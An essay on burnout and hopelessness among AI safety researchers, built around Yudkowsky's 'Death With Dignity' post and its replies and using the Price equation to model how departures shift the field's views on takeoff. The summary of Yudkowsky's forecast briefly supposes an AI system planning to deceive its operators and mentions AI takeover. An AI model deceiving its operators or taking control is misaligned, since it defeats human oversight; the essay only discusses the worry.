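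Studies of doctors suggest similar intentions. In a 2022 BMJ review, Hodkinson and colleagues found that doctors with burnout had about three times the odds of intending to leave their jobs. Much of this literature measures only intentions, partly because data on them are easier to collect than data on departures.

Even the studies of real departures mostly record people leaving an employer, so a burned-out nurse who moves to another hospital counts as turnover despite staying in nursing. Likewise, a burned-out safety researcher might move from a company to a nonprofit and recover. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni still work in AI safety, although many have moved between temporary positions. Burnout is probably linked less strongly to leaving the field than to leaving a job, because changing jobs is often enough to escape a bad manager or an impossible deadline.

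Hopelessness may be different, because a researcher who thinks alignment research cannot succeed gains little by doing it somewhere else. Burnout is about twice as common as hopelessness in Greenberg's survey, so hopelessness would have to make people leave the field at about twice the rate that burnout does to cause as many exits. That is possible, but nobody has measured either rate in AI safety.

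Whether ordinary exhaustion or a belief that research is futile causes more exits also matters for the balance of opinion. People who expect AI to take off suddenly may well be more likely to think research is futile, since a sudden takeoff leaves less time to learn from mistakes, but exhaustion has no obvious connection with how fast someone expects takeoff to be.

### The missing study

No survey described here follows the same people over time. One of the researchers behind the EA survey on personality raised this problem when discussing neuroticism. Effective altruism might attract emotionally stable people, or it might lose less stable ones, and finding out would require measuring personality over several years and tracking who dropped out. Finding out whether beliefs about takeoff affect who joins or who leaves would also require following people over time.

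A suitable study would begin with a list of named researchers, including independent ones who have no employer to report their departure. Each would give a p(doom), a timeline and a view on takeoff, all specific enough to compare. They would also fill in a standard burnout questionnaire and answer separate questions about depression and about whether they think their research can succeed. The investigators would repeat these questions about every six months and record who had scaled back, stopped publishing, changed jobs or left the field.

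Surveys would need to keep following people after they leave, or they would miss cases like Möhn, who returned in a supporting role within seven months. Asking about beliefs before anyone leaves would also avoid relying on people's memories of what they used to think.

Confidentiality would be the main practical difficulty in following respondents over time. García (2024), in *Survey*, invited members of the AI safety community to fill in an anonymous questionnaire about the psychological effects of long-term engagement with AI. Anonymity encourages honest answers, but it prevents anyone from linking those answers to a resignation two years later. The investigators would have to know respondents' names and keep them private, which would be difficult because many researchers in the field know one another and might recognise a colleague from an employer and an unusual opinion.

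The field's small size is another obstacle. If 20% of researchers who expect a fast takeoff left each year, compared with 10% of those who expect a slow one, a study would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. Over three years at the same rates, about 75 in each group would be enough. A study that began in 2022 might have recruited that many if much of the field had cooperated. In 2015, when only a few dozen people worked on AI safety, even a study that included all of them would probably have missed the difference.

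## The forum debate over hopelessness and work

No survey shows whether hopelessness drives people out of AI safety, but people in the field have argued at length about whether it should. Much of that argument dates back to 1 April 2022, when Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post whose title announced "Death With Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. The post drew more than 500 comments. Later that month, *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022) collected ways people had found to live with such a pessimistic forecast.

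### The case for working at very low odds

Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had a plan for alignment that could work in time. He thought Christiano's proposals had no chance in practice, and that Chris Olah's research on what happens inside neural networks might at best enable someone at DeepMind to warn that a system could be planning to deceive its operators. He expected DeepMind's managers to carry on anyway, because the warning would be uncertain and their competitors would be close behind. If DeepMind and Anthropic did stop, he expected Facebook's AI laboratory to destroy the world about a year later.

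Yudkowsky wrote that doubling humanity's chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%", which gives anyone who believes him an obvious reason to quit. He therefore proposed a different goal, to help humanity die with a little more dignity, and he measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival.

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% moves the odds from 1/99 to 2/98, which slightly more than doubles them. Going from 50% to 51% raises them only from 1 to about 1.04. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, each doubling of the odds is a gain of one bit, so the first improvement gains 1.01 bits and the second 0.06, although each adds one percentage point. Someone starting at 50% would have to reach 67% to gain as many bits as the move from 1% to 2%.

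Christiano disagreed with most of the post's factual claims and disliked "most of the words", but he liked this measure. A commenter in the same thread offered a simple model in which the measure suits research well. In the model, alignment succeeds if research quality passes an unknown threshold, and uncertainty about the quality follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve. The log odds of success are then the gap between the expected quality and the threshold, divided by a constant, so improving the research by a given amount adds the same number of bits wherever the threshold is.

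An optimist and a pessimist can agree on how much a piece of work helped, even if they disagree about whether it will be enough. Christiano gave the example of a breakthrough that cut his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. Measured in log-odds, the two changes are similar, at 1.2 bits and 1.0 bits, although the first looks much larger. Another commenter compared the two men to plane crash survivors swimming west towards a shore, who can agree on how far they have swum without knowing how far away the shore is.

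Bits measure progress but not how much that progress is worth. If the aim is survival, a percentage point is worth the same at 1% as at 50%. One commenter showed that maximising expected log odds can even favour the worse option. An even gamble between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of survival gives 0.55% overall, which beats a certain 0.5%, but its average log odds are lower. The answer in the thread was that log odds are a guide for the short run, while absolute probability is what counts in the long run. People who expect many more chances to help should collect small gains, just as a gambler who expects many more bets stakes only a fraction of the bankroll each time.

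Yudkowsky's account of his own effort also relies on absolute probabilities. He wrote that he had fought hardest when survival looked about 50% likely and had deliberately burned himself out "to some degree". Now that the odds were much worse, he was taking some time off, as he would again during his later sabbatical. Doubling the odds of survival adds about 17 percentage points when the odds are even but only one point when the chance is 1%, so it makes sense to spend the most energy at even odds. The post gives a reason to scale back as survival becomes less likely, but it also argues against stopping: "If you fight marginally longer, you die with marginally more dignity."

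The other reason to continue was that Yudkowsky might be wrong about something. He thought that if humanity survives, it will be because an unexpected opening appeared and people were able to use it, which would take resources, good judgement and an accurate view of their situation. He warned readers against assuming something hopeful just because everyone would die otherwise, since people rarely stop at one such assumption. A plan that depends on three independent assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, has a one in a thousand chance of fitting the real world.

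*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* presents "death with dignity" as a remedy for giving up. People who care about survival but see no decent chance of achieving it often do nothing instead of whatever has the best chance. They can try to change their psychology, which is hard. They can persuade themselves there is hope, but a false belief tends to distort other beliefs. Or they can change their goal to one they can make progress on, as soldiers do when they resolve to fight to the last breath.

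Because of the date, many readers wondered how much of the post was a joke. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, wrote that the only joking parts were the title and the answer to the last question, in which Yudkowsky half pretends that the whole post is an April Fools' joke. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk. It did not require its researchers to think in terms of dignity, and not all of them considered survival so unlikely.

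The person Bensinger was answering said that some people in the field felt "hung out to dry" because Yudkowsky seemed to expect most approaches other than MIRI's to fail, including some inspired by the rationalist community, and had not said what the people pursuing them should do instead. Bensinger suggested looking for new approaches, making AI systems easier to understand, and building teams that could take advantage of a lucky surprise. He wanted more people to try to solve alignment, even if they started out expecting to fail.

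### What the framing did to motivation

Jeffrey Ladish replied within days in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). For the sake of argument, he accepted that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should maximise its log odds of survival. He objected to the slogan as demotivating and depressing. When he searched for the phrase "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill people choosing to end their lives.

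Ladish preferred the expression "playing to your outs," from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is losing badly works out which unlikely draws could still win the game and prepares for one of them. The player knows that defeat is probable but keeps trying until the game ends. Ladish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's but that the difference in mood mattered.

Several readers thought the change went beyond mood. A *Magic* player knows which cards are in the deck, but nobody knows all the ways out of an AI catastrophe. Someone who stakes everything on one way out could ruin others they haven't noticed. Another reader imagined a hundred people playing to their own outs and getting in one another's way. Ladish took the danger of rash plans seriously, but he thought the bigger problem was that too few people were trying to make good ones.

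Ladish's evidence for that shortage was a conversation the day before with a leading alignment researcher, whose motivation "had taken a hit" from Yudkowsky's constant talk of plans failing. He did not know how large or common the effect was. Still, this researcher had apparently lost motivation from hearing the message without adopting it, which is a problem for the argument in *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* that people who find the mindset harmful won't use it.

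Readers of the original post reacted in opposite ways. One said it "literally brought me to tears" and guessed that such forecasts badly hurt 10% to 40% of AI researchers. In the most prominent reply, a reader called the dignity framing emotionally "tantamount to giving up". Others were relieved. One found it "really sane and healthy" to stop having to believe that a plan would work, and compared the change to noticing solid ground underfoot. Another concluded that the experts had no idea what to do, and so finally decided to work on alignment.

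The same pessimistic message could therefore push one person towards the field and another away from it. The comments cannot show which effect was larger, because people who felt too discouraged to continue may have closed the page without commenting, and a reader who announced a decision to work on alignment may not have followed through. Bensinger advised people to try several attitudes and keep whichever worked for them. A commenter on Ladish's post described using two at different times, and said that a period of mourning and acceptance in 2017 had been important but was the wrong mood for getting through a day's work.

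The worry about newcomers returned in 2024, when MIRI announced that it was putting policy and communications ahead of research. A commenter on the announcement estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to solve the alignment problem with original ideas, and that many of them shared the same basic concepts, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was too hard. Physics was in a similar position in the late nineteenth century, when researchers spent decades looking for the ether, the substance they thought carried light. Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the ideas behind special relativity but could not give up the old notions of space and time. Progress looked impossible until Einstein replaced those notions, and then it came quickly.

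This is a good argument against treating alignment as insoluble, since 20 people with similar training have made only a few independent attempts. It is a weaker argument that anyone will solve the problem in time. The commenter thought a solution was possible within ten years, but the physicists had no deadline. Einstein is also better remembered than people whose original ideas led nowhere. MIRI was pessimistic about the time available as well as the difficulty, and the small number of attempts has little bearing on the time.

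The commenter also feared that a "miasma of generalized hopelessness" would make people less likely to try. If it did, the pessimism would be partly self-fulfilling, because fewer original attempts would mean a lower chance of success. It would also change the field without anyone resigning, because a student who chose another career after reading that the problem is hopeless would not appear in a list of departures.

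### Which comes first, hopelessness or burnout

Burnout and depression in AI safety usually come from a lack of hope rather than overwork, according to a LessWrong advice post. Its author knew many people who had taken weeks or months off and returned to find nothing had changed. A commenter agreed, having spent a few years away from AI safety with it still on their mind. Sotala's relief at stopping is evidence against the post's claim.

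If a holiday doesn't relieve burnout, hopelessness isn't necessarily the cause, because a difficult manager or an expiring grant will also still be there afterwards. Greenberg's survey is evidence against the claim that hopelessness is usually the cause. Burnout was about twice as common as hopelessness among respondents, so even if every hopeless respondent was also burned out, about half of the burned-out respondents were not hopeless. The proportion could be different in AI safety alone.

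The advice post recognises that depression and burnout can produce hopelessness as well as result from it, and it proposes two questions to tell which is happening:

1. Is the person hopeless about other things too, or only about AI safety? If most plans look hopeless, the hopelessness is probably a symptom.
2. Which came first? Someone who gave AI safety poor odds for years and felt fine probably has some other problem now.

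The first question works best for distinguishing a pessimistic forecast from depression, which tends to affect a person's outlook on everything. It is much less useful for distinguishing the forecast from burnout, which the WHO defines as specific to work. An exhausted researcher may become cynical about alignment but remain cheerful about other parts of life. That person's answer would make hopelessness look like the cause of the exhaustion, when it could easily be the result.

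It can also go wrong in the other direction. Someone who expects the world to end within five years has good reason to feel differently about a pension, a doctorate or having children. Their hopelessness would extend far beyond AI safety, as it does in depression, but the forecast would still be the cause.

It is sensible to ask whether pessimism or exhaustion came first, but the answer may not show whether one caused the other. People can tolerate a bad forecast for years before it wears them down, and the feared date may get closer while the forecast stays the same. The order is also hard to establish, because exhaustion seldom has a clear starting date and people in low spirits may remember their earlier opinions as darker than they were. A diary or a dated series of public estimates would help, though few researchers have kept one.

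Soares comes close to having such a series. Bensinger cites a 2014 press report in which Soares gave a 5% chance of building enough safeguards into advanced AI. Soares became more hopeful after the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, where several influential people seemed to understand the problem, but he later became more pessimistic again. He led MIRI for eight years after giving the 5% estimate, so very low hope is evidently not enough by itself to make someone stop working.

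Other people say their trouble began with the forecast. One LessWrong commenter felt deep terror on first reading Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, and spent nearly a year "burned out, weeping at night" at the thought of losing everyone they loved. They later considered similar warnings accurate but said the terror no longer held them. They also described themselves as naturally prone to fear and dread, so the forecast might have done less harm to another reader. They do not say whether they worked in AI safety, but their recovery is still informative because it did not depend on becoming more optimistic.

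Despair can also lead to more work. One activist remembered breaking down in tears when they finally felt that the world was going to end and that they were not doing enough about it. They then founded a local group of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, although they were terrified of speaking to strangers. Most people were nice to them, and they enjoyed it.

In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), Yudkowsky suggested that people's expectations of themselves also matter. He thought some people behave badly under stress partly because they have told themselves that anyone would. His own methods were to reject the role of tormented prophet as a cliché, to remember that the end of the world was not about him, and to decide to stay sane. He doubted that many readers could copy them. He added that medication might fix problems with a physical cause more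 easily than clear thinking would.

Sotala replied that the difficulty may be knowing what a sane response would be. People whose sense of meaning depends on leaving a mark on the world will not know what to do with their lives if no world will be left. A forecast could plausibly cause burnout this way without any extra hours of work. This also suggests why deciding to stay calm might not be enough, since a calm person still needs a reason to work.

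Hopelessness and burnout probably feed each other in many cases. An exhausted researcher achieves less, takes the poor results as evidence that the work is futile, and then finds it harder to work. Which comes first still matters for the balance of opinion in the field. If exhaustion makes people hopeless, some of those who leave as pessimists were moderates a year earlier. A survey taken just before they left would make it look as though the field was losing its original pessimists, even though tired people of every opinion were leaving.

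### When a low chance of success justifies stopping

The LessWrong advice on hopelessness is that people should stop doing work that they conclude, after thinking rationally, is too unlikely to help. But that decision depends directly only on how much a person's work changes humanity's chance of survival, not on how high that chance is. A career that adds one in a million to the chance of survival saves 8,000 of the world's roughly 8 billion people in expectation, whether the overall chance is 2% or 60%.

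An EA Forum commenter used similar reasoning to stay. They had spent months considering leaving AI safety because they could not predict the indirect effects of anything they did. For example, Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI in the hope of making AI safer. The commenter decided that dropping out would not help anyone, since AGI would still arrive and the people shaping it would on average care less about humanity. They thought that even if there was a 99% chance that nobody could know what would help, a 1% chance of finding a few reliable strategies made the search worthwhile.

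This argument includes the small chance of helping but leaves out the chance of doing harm. If a career has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction and the same chance of causing it, the expected benefit is zero. The commenter was replying to someone who avoided AI work because they believed effective altruists had made the risk worse. The argument also compares working on AI safety with doing nothing about it, although a researcher usually has other options, including different work on the same problem. A small chance of helping is a poor reason to stay in one job if another offers a better chance.

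A defender of Yudkowsky's post illustrated this with someone who decides early in life to build a time machine. The benefits would be so enormous that giving up seems unthinkable, and as the evidence gets worse, the inventor's plans rely more and more on time travel being possible. The inventor would do better to choose a smaller goal, such as a flying car. Applied to alignment, the analogy supports dropping a failed research programme and changing post or role while staying in the field.

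Others reach the same conclusion about particular employers or kinds of research. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that one more safety researcher at a leading AI company is unlikely to improve the odds much, because no company has a workable way to align AI smarter than people. The employee's contract might also require them to keep any important discovery secret. According to MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares went further, and by 2024 both thought that humanity should not be attempting technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted people to find ways to enhance human intelligence first, then leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Anyone who agreed would have a strong reason to stop technical research but would still have plenty of other work to do.

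In June 2025 a LessWrong user asked when people should stop pursuing technical safety careers, this time because AI might succeed at the research without them. Language models could already do some basic safety research. If developers are about to build an AI that does alignment research safely, and so well that human efforts become obsolete, training a new human researcher has little value. The most useful work would be making sure that AI companies deploy the system, let it solve the problem and apply its solution before they build anything they can't control. There would be few jobs managing fleets of AI researchers, and beginners probably should not get them.

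The user did not claim that such an AI was possible. If it isn't, people should in principle continue until somebody solves alignment or AI takes over. Timing is difficult because a student has to decide years before knowing which of these will happen. For weeks or years, people might also be able to work usefully alongside the machines. Somebody who leaves for this reason may be quite optimistic about AI, but could easily look like a pessimist who had given up, since both would say their research no longer mattered.

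One commenter read "Death With Dignity" more literally and proposed a kind of hospice for civilisation. Doctors usually offer hospice care to patients they expect to die within six months, and it puts comfort ahead of cure. The commenter argued that people should likewise turn to making life good once they can no longer delay the end of the world, but thought a one-year delay would still be worth a great deal. Yudkowsky's measure, the log odds of survival, does not count this benefit. A year's delay that leaves the final outcome unchanged does not improve those odds, but it gives about 8 billion people another year of life. Even someone certain of extinction can therefore have a reason to keep working on slowing AI down.

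Decisions about how hard to work should also account for harm to the researcher. Scammell and DivineMango summarise an essay by Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, on when to "borrow from the future" by working to exhaustion. She thinks AI is an emergency in an important sense, but that for most people burning out now will help less than working at a pace they can keep up. Valentine, another writer in their collection, addressed readers living in constant terror of AI. He told them that the body's readiness to run or fight is a response to dangers that unfold in minutes, unlike AI risk, and urged those who had had enough to get out of that state before doing anything else. One reader objected that this made recovery sound like a condition for useful work. The reader thought that almost everyone who has done good and important work was still coming to terms with their fears at the time.

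## How departures change the mix of opinion in a field

Even if hopelessness drove people out of AI safety, the balance of opinion in the field may have hardly changed. It would stay the same if people of every view left at the same rate, and even very lopsided departures might have little effect if hundreds of newcomers arrived afterwards. Psychologists have studied the same problem in companies, and evolutionary biologists in animal populations. Their methods can be used to work out how large the effect could be.

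### Who leaves a group

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed the attraction–selection–attrition theory, which explains why members of an organisation come to resemble one another. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, summarise it as a cycle in which people seek out organisations whose members are like them, organisations choose applicants who are like their members, and misfits leave. Schneider was thinking mainly of personality and interests, but the theory could also apply to beliefs about AI.

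The theory predicts that different organisations will lose different kinds of people. Someone who expected gradual change would have been a misfit at MIRI, as Taylor was with her longer timelines, while someone who expected a fast takeoff might have been a misfit at an organisation that studied current language models. If both moved to organisations that suited them better, each organisation would become more uniform, but the field's overall balance of opinion would stay the same. The field would lose fast-takeoff believers this way only if they felt out of place everywhere in it.

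*Opinion dynamics on a group structured adaptive network* (2009) found a similar difference between groups and the whole population in a computer simulation. Simulated people moved towards a neighbour's opinion if it was already close to their own, and could change groups when they disagreed with their current one. A few large, cohesive groups formed, without small extremist ones on the edges, but the population had the same number of opinion clusters as it would have had without groups.

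Schneider's theory is popular but poorly tested. In *Do the People Make the Place?*, Van Iddekinge, Harrison and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 6,000 articles that cited the theory and found 321 studies that based hypotheses on it. Only 77 of those tested any part of it, and only one published study directly tested its central claim, that the cycle makes organisations more homogeneous.

One direct test, *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*, followed organisations over several waves of data and found that they became more homogeneous in personality. Selection contributed more to this than either attraction or attrition. If AI safety works the same way, hiring and funding decisions have probably shaped the field's mix of opinion more than resignations have.

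Jackson and Chung also warn that researchers can attribute an effect to the wrong difference between people. A team with mixed personalities may quarrel because it contains rival occupations, and a study that measured only personality would miss this. Many of MIRI's fast-takeoff believers were mathematicians doing an unusual kind of research. If they left at a higher rate than other safety researchers, it could have been because of their views on takeoff or because there were few jobs in their speciality.

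Some cults become more fanatical after a prophecy fails. In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2007) suggested that this could happen even if no individual became more fanatical, because the most sceptical members would be the first to leave. The usual explanation is that members who have given up everything for a belief cannot bear to admit a mistake, so each of them believes more strongly.

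He took the idea from physics. Physicists can cool a cloud of trapped atoms by letting the fastest ones escape, since each takes more than its share of energy, which lowers the average energy of the rest. One of his examples was a mailing list for transhumanists where a small left-wing group kept insulting the libertarians. Most of the libertarians left, most of the rest stopped posting, and the list moved well to the left. His examples are anecdotes, and he gave no figures for who left or what they believed.

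The people said to have left AI safety are those with the most extreme views, whereas a cult whose prophecy fails is expected to lose its doubters. The difference makes some sense. A failed prophecy is evidence against the cult's belief, which gives doubters the most reason to leave. Rapid AI progress without a solution to alignment looks like confirmation to people who expected disaster, and it may demoralise them more than anyone else.

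*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* describes a second stage. After the moderates leave, the remaining members hear mostly from one another and may individually grow more extreme. Early departures can therefore change the views of those who stay. In AI safety, a researcher who is undecided about takeoff might drift towards the gradual view because the colleague who argued against it has left.

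Opinion in a field can become more extreme without anyone leaving. *Extremism and Social Learning* (Glaeser and Sunstein, 2007) discusses group polarisation, in which people who talk among themselves often end up holding their original views more strongly. A field that leaned slightly towards gradual takeoff in 2018 could have leaned heavily towards it by 2022 through discussion alone. A shift in average opinion is therefore weak evidence that anyone left.

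### The arithmetic of unequal exits

Suppose everyone in a field expects either a fast or a slow takeoff. Let p be the share who expect a fast one, a the fraction of them who leave over some period, and b the fraction of the others who leave. After the exits, the share expecting a fast takeoff is:

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

Departures change the balance of opinion only if fast-takeoff and slow-takeoff believers leave at different rates. If a and b are both 60%, the field loses 60% of its members, but the share who believe in a fast takeoff is still p. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the number of fast-takeoff believers for each slow-takeoff believer. Exits multiply those odds by (1 − a)/(1 − b).

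A study of doctors illustrates how unequal exit rates can be. *Estimating institutional physician turnover attributable to self-reported burnout and associated financial burden* followed 472 doctors at two hospitals affiliated with Stanford University. In 2013, 26% of them reported burnout. Within two years, 13% of all the doctors had left, and those with burnout were 2.1 times as likely to have left as the rest. That implies exit rates of roughly 21% for burned-out doctors and 10% for the others.

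According to the formula, departures at these rates would by themselves have lowered the burned-out share of the original doctors from 26% to about 24%. The mix hardly changed because most doctors in both groups stayed, even though the burned-out doctors left at twice the rate of the others.

Other workplaces show smaller differences or none. *Burnout in UK care home staff and its effect on staff turnover* (Costello, Cooper and colleagues, 2019) studied 2,062 staff in 97 care home units and found no association between burnout and a unit's turnover, though few of the staff were very burned out. A 2026 review, *Work Demands, Burnout, and Withdrawal Behaviors Among Healthcare Workers*, found more consistent evidence that exhausted staff were more likely to leave. All of this evidence concerns burnout, and nobody has measured how exit rates differ between people with different views on takeoff.

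The mix of opinion in a field can change in three ways: people leave, people who stay change their minds, and newcomers bring their own opinions. Biologists separate similar effects with the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one population to its descendants. One term measures the effect of individuals with the trait leaving more or fewer descendants than others, and another measures the effect of descendants differing from their ancestors.

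*Evolution with Stochastic Fitness and Stochastic Migration* points out that an individual can count as its own descendant at a later time, so the equation can describe a workforce. A researcher who stays has one descendant, and one who leaves has none. The first term then measures the effect of differences in who leaves, and the second measures the effect of people changing their minds.

Newcomers are harder to fit in because they have no ancestor in the original population. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change*, solved this by allowing any pattern of links between ancestors and descendants, including none. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* explains that the extended versions account for migration with additional terms. For a belief that people either hold or don't, the change in its share is the sum of three parts:

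- **Exits:** −p(1 − p)(a − b)/s, where s is the fraction of the original members who stay.
- **Changes of mind:** the net number of stayers who adopt the belief, divided by the number of stayers.
- **Entry:** n(q − r), where n is the newcomers' share of the final field, q is the share of newcomers with the belief, and r is its share among the stayers after some have changed their minds.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when opinion is evenly divided. If only 5% of a field expects a fast takeoff, unequal exits can lower that share by at most five percentage points. They can lower it by much more in a field that starts at 50%.

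These sums are exact, but they don't identify causes. If an undecided researcher changed their mind because a colleague left, the sums would count that under changes of mind, not departures.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A field begins with 50 researchers, half of whom expect a fast takeoff. Eight of the fast-takeoff believers and four of the others leave, so the exit rates are 32% and 16%, about the same ratio as among the Stanford doctors. Then four of the remaining fast-takeoff believers change their minds. Finally, 262 people join, of whom 52 expect a fast takeoff.

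| Stage | Expect fast | Expect slow | Total | Share expecting fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% |
| After 12 people leave | 17 | 21 | 38 | 44.7% |
| After 4 change their minds | 13 | 25 | 38 | 34.2% |
| After 262 people join | 65 | 235 | 300 | 21.7% |

The share falls by 28.3 percentage points. Departures account for 5.3 points, changes of mind for 10.5 and newcomers for 12.5. On this accounting, departures explain a little under a fifth of the decline.

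That overstates their final effect. If the 12 departures had been split evenly between the two sides, 19 fast-takeoff believers would have remained instead of 17. If they had changed their minds at the same rate, 4 in 17, about 14.5 of them would still expect a fast takeoff. With the same newcomers, the final fast-takeoff share would have been 22.2%. The unequal exits therefore lowered that share by half a percentage point, or about one and a half people out of 300.

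The 5.3 points shrink to half a point for two reasons. Some of the extra people who left would have changed their minds anyway. The original researchers who stayed also make up only 13% of the final field, so even a large change in their opinions would have little effect on the overall average.

Newcomers would limit the effect of even an extreme exodus. If all 25 fast-takeoff believers had left, along with the same four others, newcomers would still have brought the final share of believers to 18%, compared with 25% if nobody had left or changed their mind. Without newcomers or changes of mind, about 19 of the 25 believers and four of the others would have had to leave for the share to fall to roughly 22%.

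Headcounts give a new graduate the same weight as the founder of a research programme, but few people in the field would. If each original member had ten times a newcomer's influence, the weighted share expecting a fast takeoff would be 28.3% after the unequal exits and 30.7% after equal ones. That gap of about 2.4 points is nearly five times the headcount gap, but still small compared with the overall decline.

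### How fast the real field grew

In the example, the field grows sixfold over seven years, or about 29% a year. The real field probably grew at least that fast. The best-documented count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), counts researchers organisation by organisation, adds independent researchers, and collects others' earlier estimates. The table also includes one researcher's recollection of the field's size in 2015 and a 2025 update of the count.

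| Year | Full-time workers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | At most 30 | Recollection of a researcher active at the time |
| 2017 | About 30, technical | Benjamin Todd |
| 2020 | About 50, technical | Vox |
| 2021 | Fewer than 100, technical | A presentation |
| 2022 | About 300 technical and 100 non-technical | Count by organisation |
| 2025 | About 600 technical and 500 non-technical | Updated count by organisation |

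The table exaggerates the growth between 2021 and 2022 because the later count included organisations that other counts had left out. Todd used one method for both of his figures and estimated that there were only about 100 technical researchers in 2022, which means growth of 27% a year from 2017. A model in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* gives 28% a year since 2000, though it assumes that each organisation grew steadily from nothing to its size in 2022.

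All these figures are rough and depend heavily on who counts as a safety researcher. The 2022 count ranges from 140 to 761 people. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, thought everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people at most. The 2025 update counted 1,100, but nearly half of them did policy, advocacy or other non-technical work.

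Even on the low estimates, most people in the field in 2022 had joined since 2017. The number of newcomers is also higher than net growth, because some of them replace people who left. If a field grows from 100 to 128 people in a year while 20 leave, 48 must have joined.

By 2025, the 38 people who stayed in the example would make up about 3% of a field of 1,100, and losing one and a half believers through unequal exits would lower the share expecting a fast takeoff by about a seventh of a percentage point. Anyone trying to explain a large fall in that share would first want to know what the newcomers believed.

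Growth also reduces how much any one organisation can affect the average opinion in the field. The 2022 count included about 10 technical researchers at MIRI out of 277, so the field would have lost less than 4% of them if everyone in MIRI's group had quit that year. In 2015, when the whole field may have had 30 people, MIRI's seven or so were nearly a quarter of it. Departures before about 2018 could have shifted the average far more at the time, but later growth has also had the longest to dilute their effect.

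### When a few exits matter more

The weakest assumption in the calculation so far is that departures don't affect who joins the field or what views newcomers hold. Senior researchers hire, teach and advise funders, and Möhn's experience shows how much a beginner can depend on having someone who can vouch for them.

At the other extreme, suppose newcomers copied the balance of opinion among the researchers already there. In the invented example, the final share would be 34.2% after the unequal exits and 38.2% after equal ones, so growth would preserve the whole four-point gap instead of shrinking it to half a point. The real effect is presumably somewhere in between, since newcomers read widely, arrive with their own opinions and increasingly learn about AI by using it.

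Departures may also discourage like-minded people from joining. If each of the two extra fast-takeoff believers who left had put off five others, equal exits would have given a field of 310 people, with 24.7% expecting a fast takeoff. That is three points above the actual 21.7%, and most of the difference comes from people who never joined and so would not appear on any list of departures.

Departures can also weaken a view more than the drop in numbers suggests if only a few people can explain it well. The nearest evidence comes from biology and medicine. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined the fields of eminent life scientists who died early. It found that after the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published fewer articles in those fields, while outsiders published more and drew on different earlier research.

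In the working-paper version, which covered 452 scientists, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that articles by non-collaborators increased by 8.6% on average after a scientist's death. These articles were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seemed reluctant to challenge a leading scientist who was still alive, and they entered mainly where a field was less hostile to outside ideas.

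Few of these scientists can have died because of their opinions, so their early deaths are useful evidence. When a researcher quits in despair, the programme may already have been failing, which makes it hard to tell whether the departure caused the decline. The deaths suggest that losing a leading figure can itself weaken one school of thought and help another grow.

The parallel with AI safety is imperfect, though. Yudkowsky and Soares, the leading advocates of fast takeoff, did not leave. The closest thing to a star's absence was MIRI's period of secrecy after 2018. Outsiders also didn't need a star to leave before they could enter AI safety, since the success of language models was drawing them in anyway.

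The formula also applies to the written debate, where a researcher who stops publishing counts as an exit. Suppose 10 of the original 25 fast-takeoff believers stopped publishing but stayed in the field, and everyone else kept publishing. The workforce would still be evenly divided, but only 15 of the 40 people still publishing, or 37.5%, would expect a fast takeoff.

Leaving can also increase someone's influence, as it did for Kokotajlo. Giving every original member who stays a weight of ten and everyone who leaves a weight of zero would wrongly treat his departure as a loss of influence.

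### Why a survey of those who remain can mislead

Researchers in occupational health have dealt with a version of this problem since 1885. People with jobs are healthier on average than the general population, partly because severely ill people are seldom hired and often have to stop working. *Quantification of the healthy worker effect* describes how this can make a harmful workplace look safe. If a chemical makes the most vulnerable workers ill and they quit, a medical examination of the remaining workers will find them in good health.

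Comparing workers only with one another does not fully solve the problem. *Metalworking fluids and cancer mortality in a US autoworker cohort (1941–2015)* notes that the workers least susceptible to harm stay longest and so accumulate the most exposure. High exposure can then appear together with good health. The study included only people who had already worked for three years, so it missed anyone the job had driven out before then.

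Experienced pessimists in AI safety, such as Soares, are survivors in the same sense. Their ability to work under a bleak forecast is weak evidence of how most people would cope, because people who could not bear it would have been less likely to stay in the field long enough to become well known.

Different combinations of exits and changes of mind can also produce the same survey result. In the invented example, 13 of the 38 researchers who remained expected a fast takeoff after others had changed their minds. If only four fast-takeoff believers had left instead, along with eight of the others, exits would have raised the fast-takeoff share from 50% to 55%. If eight of the remaining believers had then changed their minds, the result would still have been 13 out of 38.

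A survey of the 38 who remain would produce the same result in both cases, 34.2%, even though exits pushed opinion in opposite directions. Asking them what they used to think would help tell the cases apart, since four would report a change of mind in the first and eight in the second. But people may misremember, and the survey would still miss those who left.

Low response rates can also hide or exaggerate the effect of exits. The survey in *Burnout among public health workers in Canada*, like Greenberg's, may have missed burned-out workers who had left and over-represented those who stayed. In AI safety, someone who believes in a fast takeoff but has lost interest in the debate may ignore a survey of the field while still working in it.

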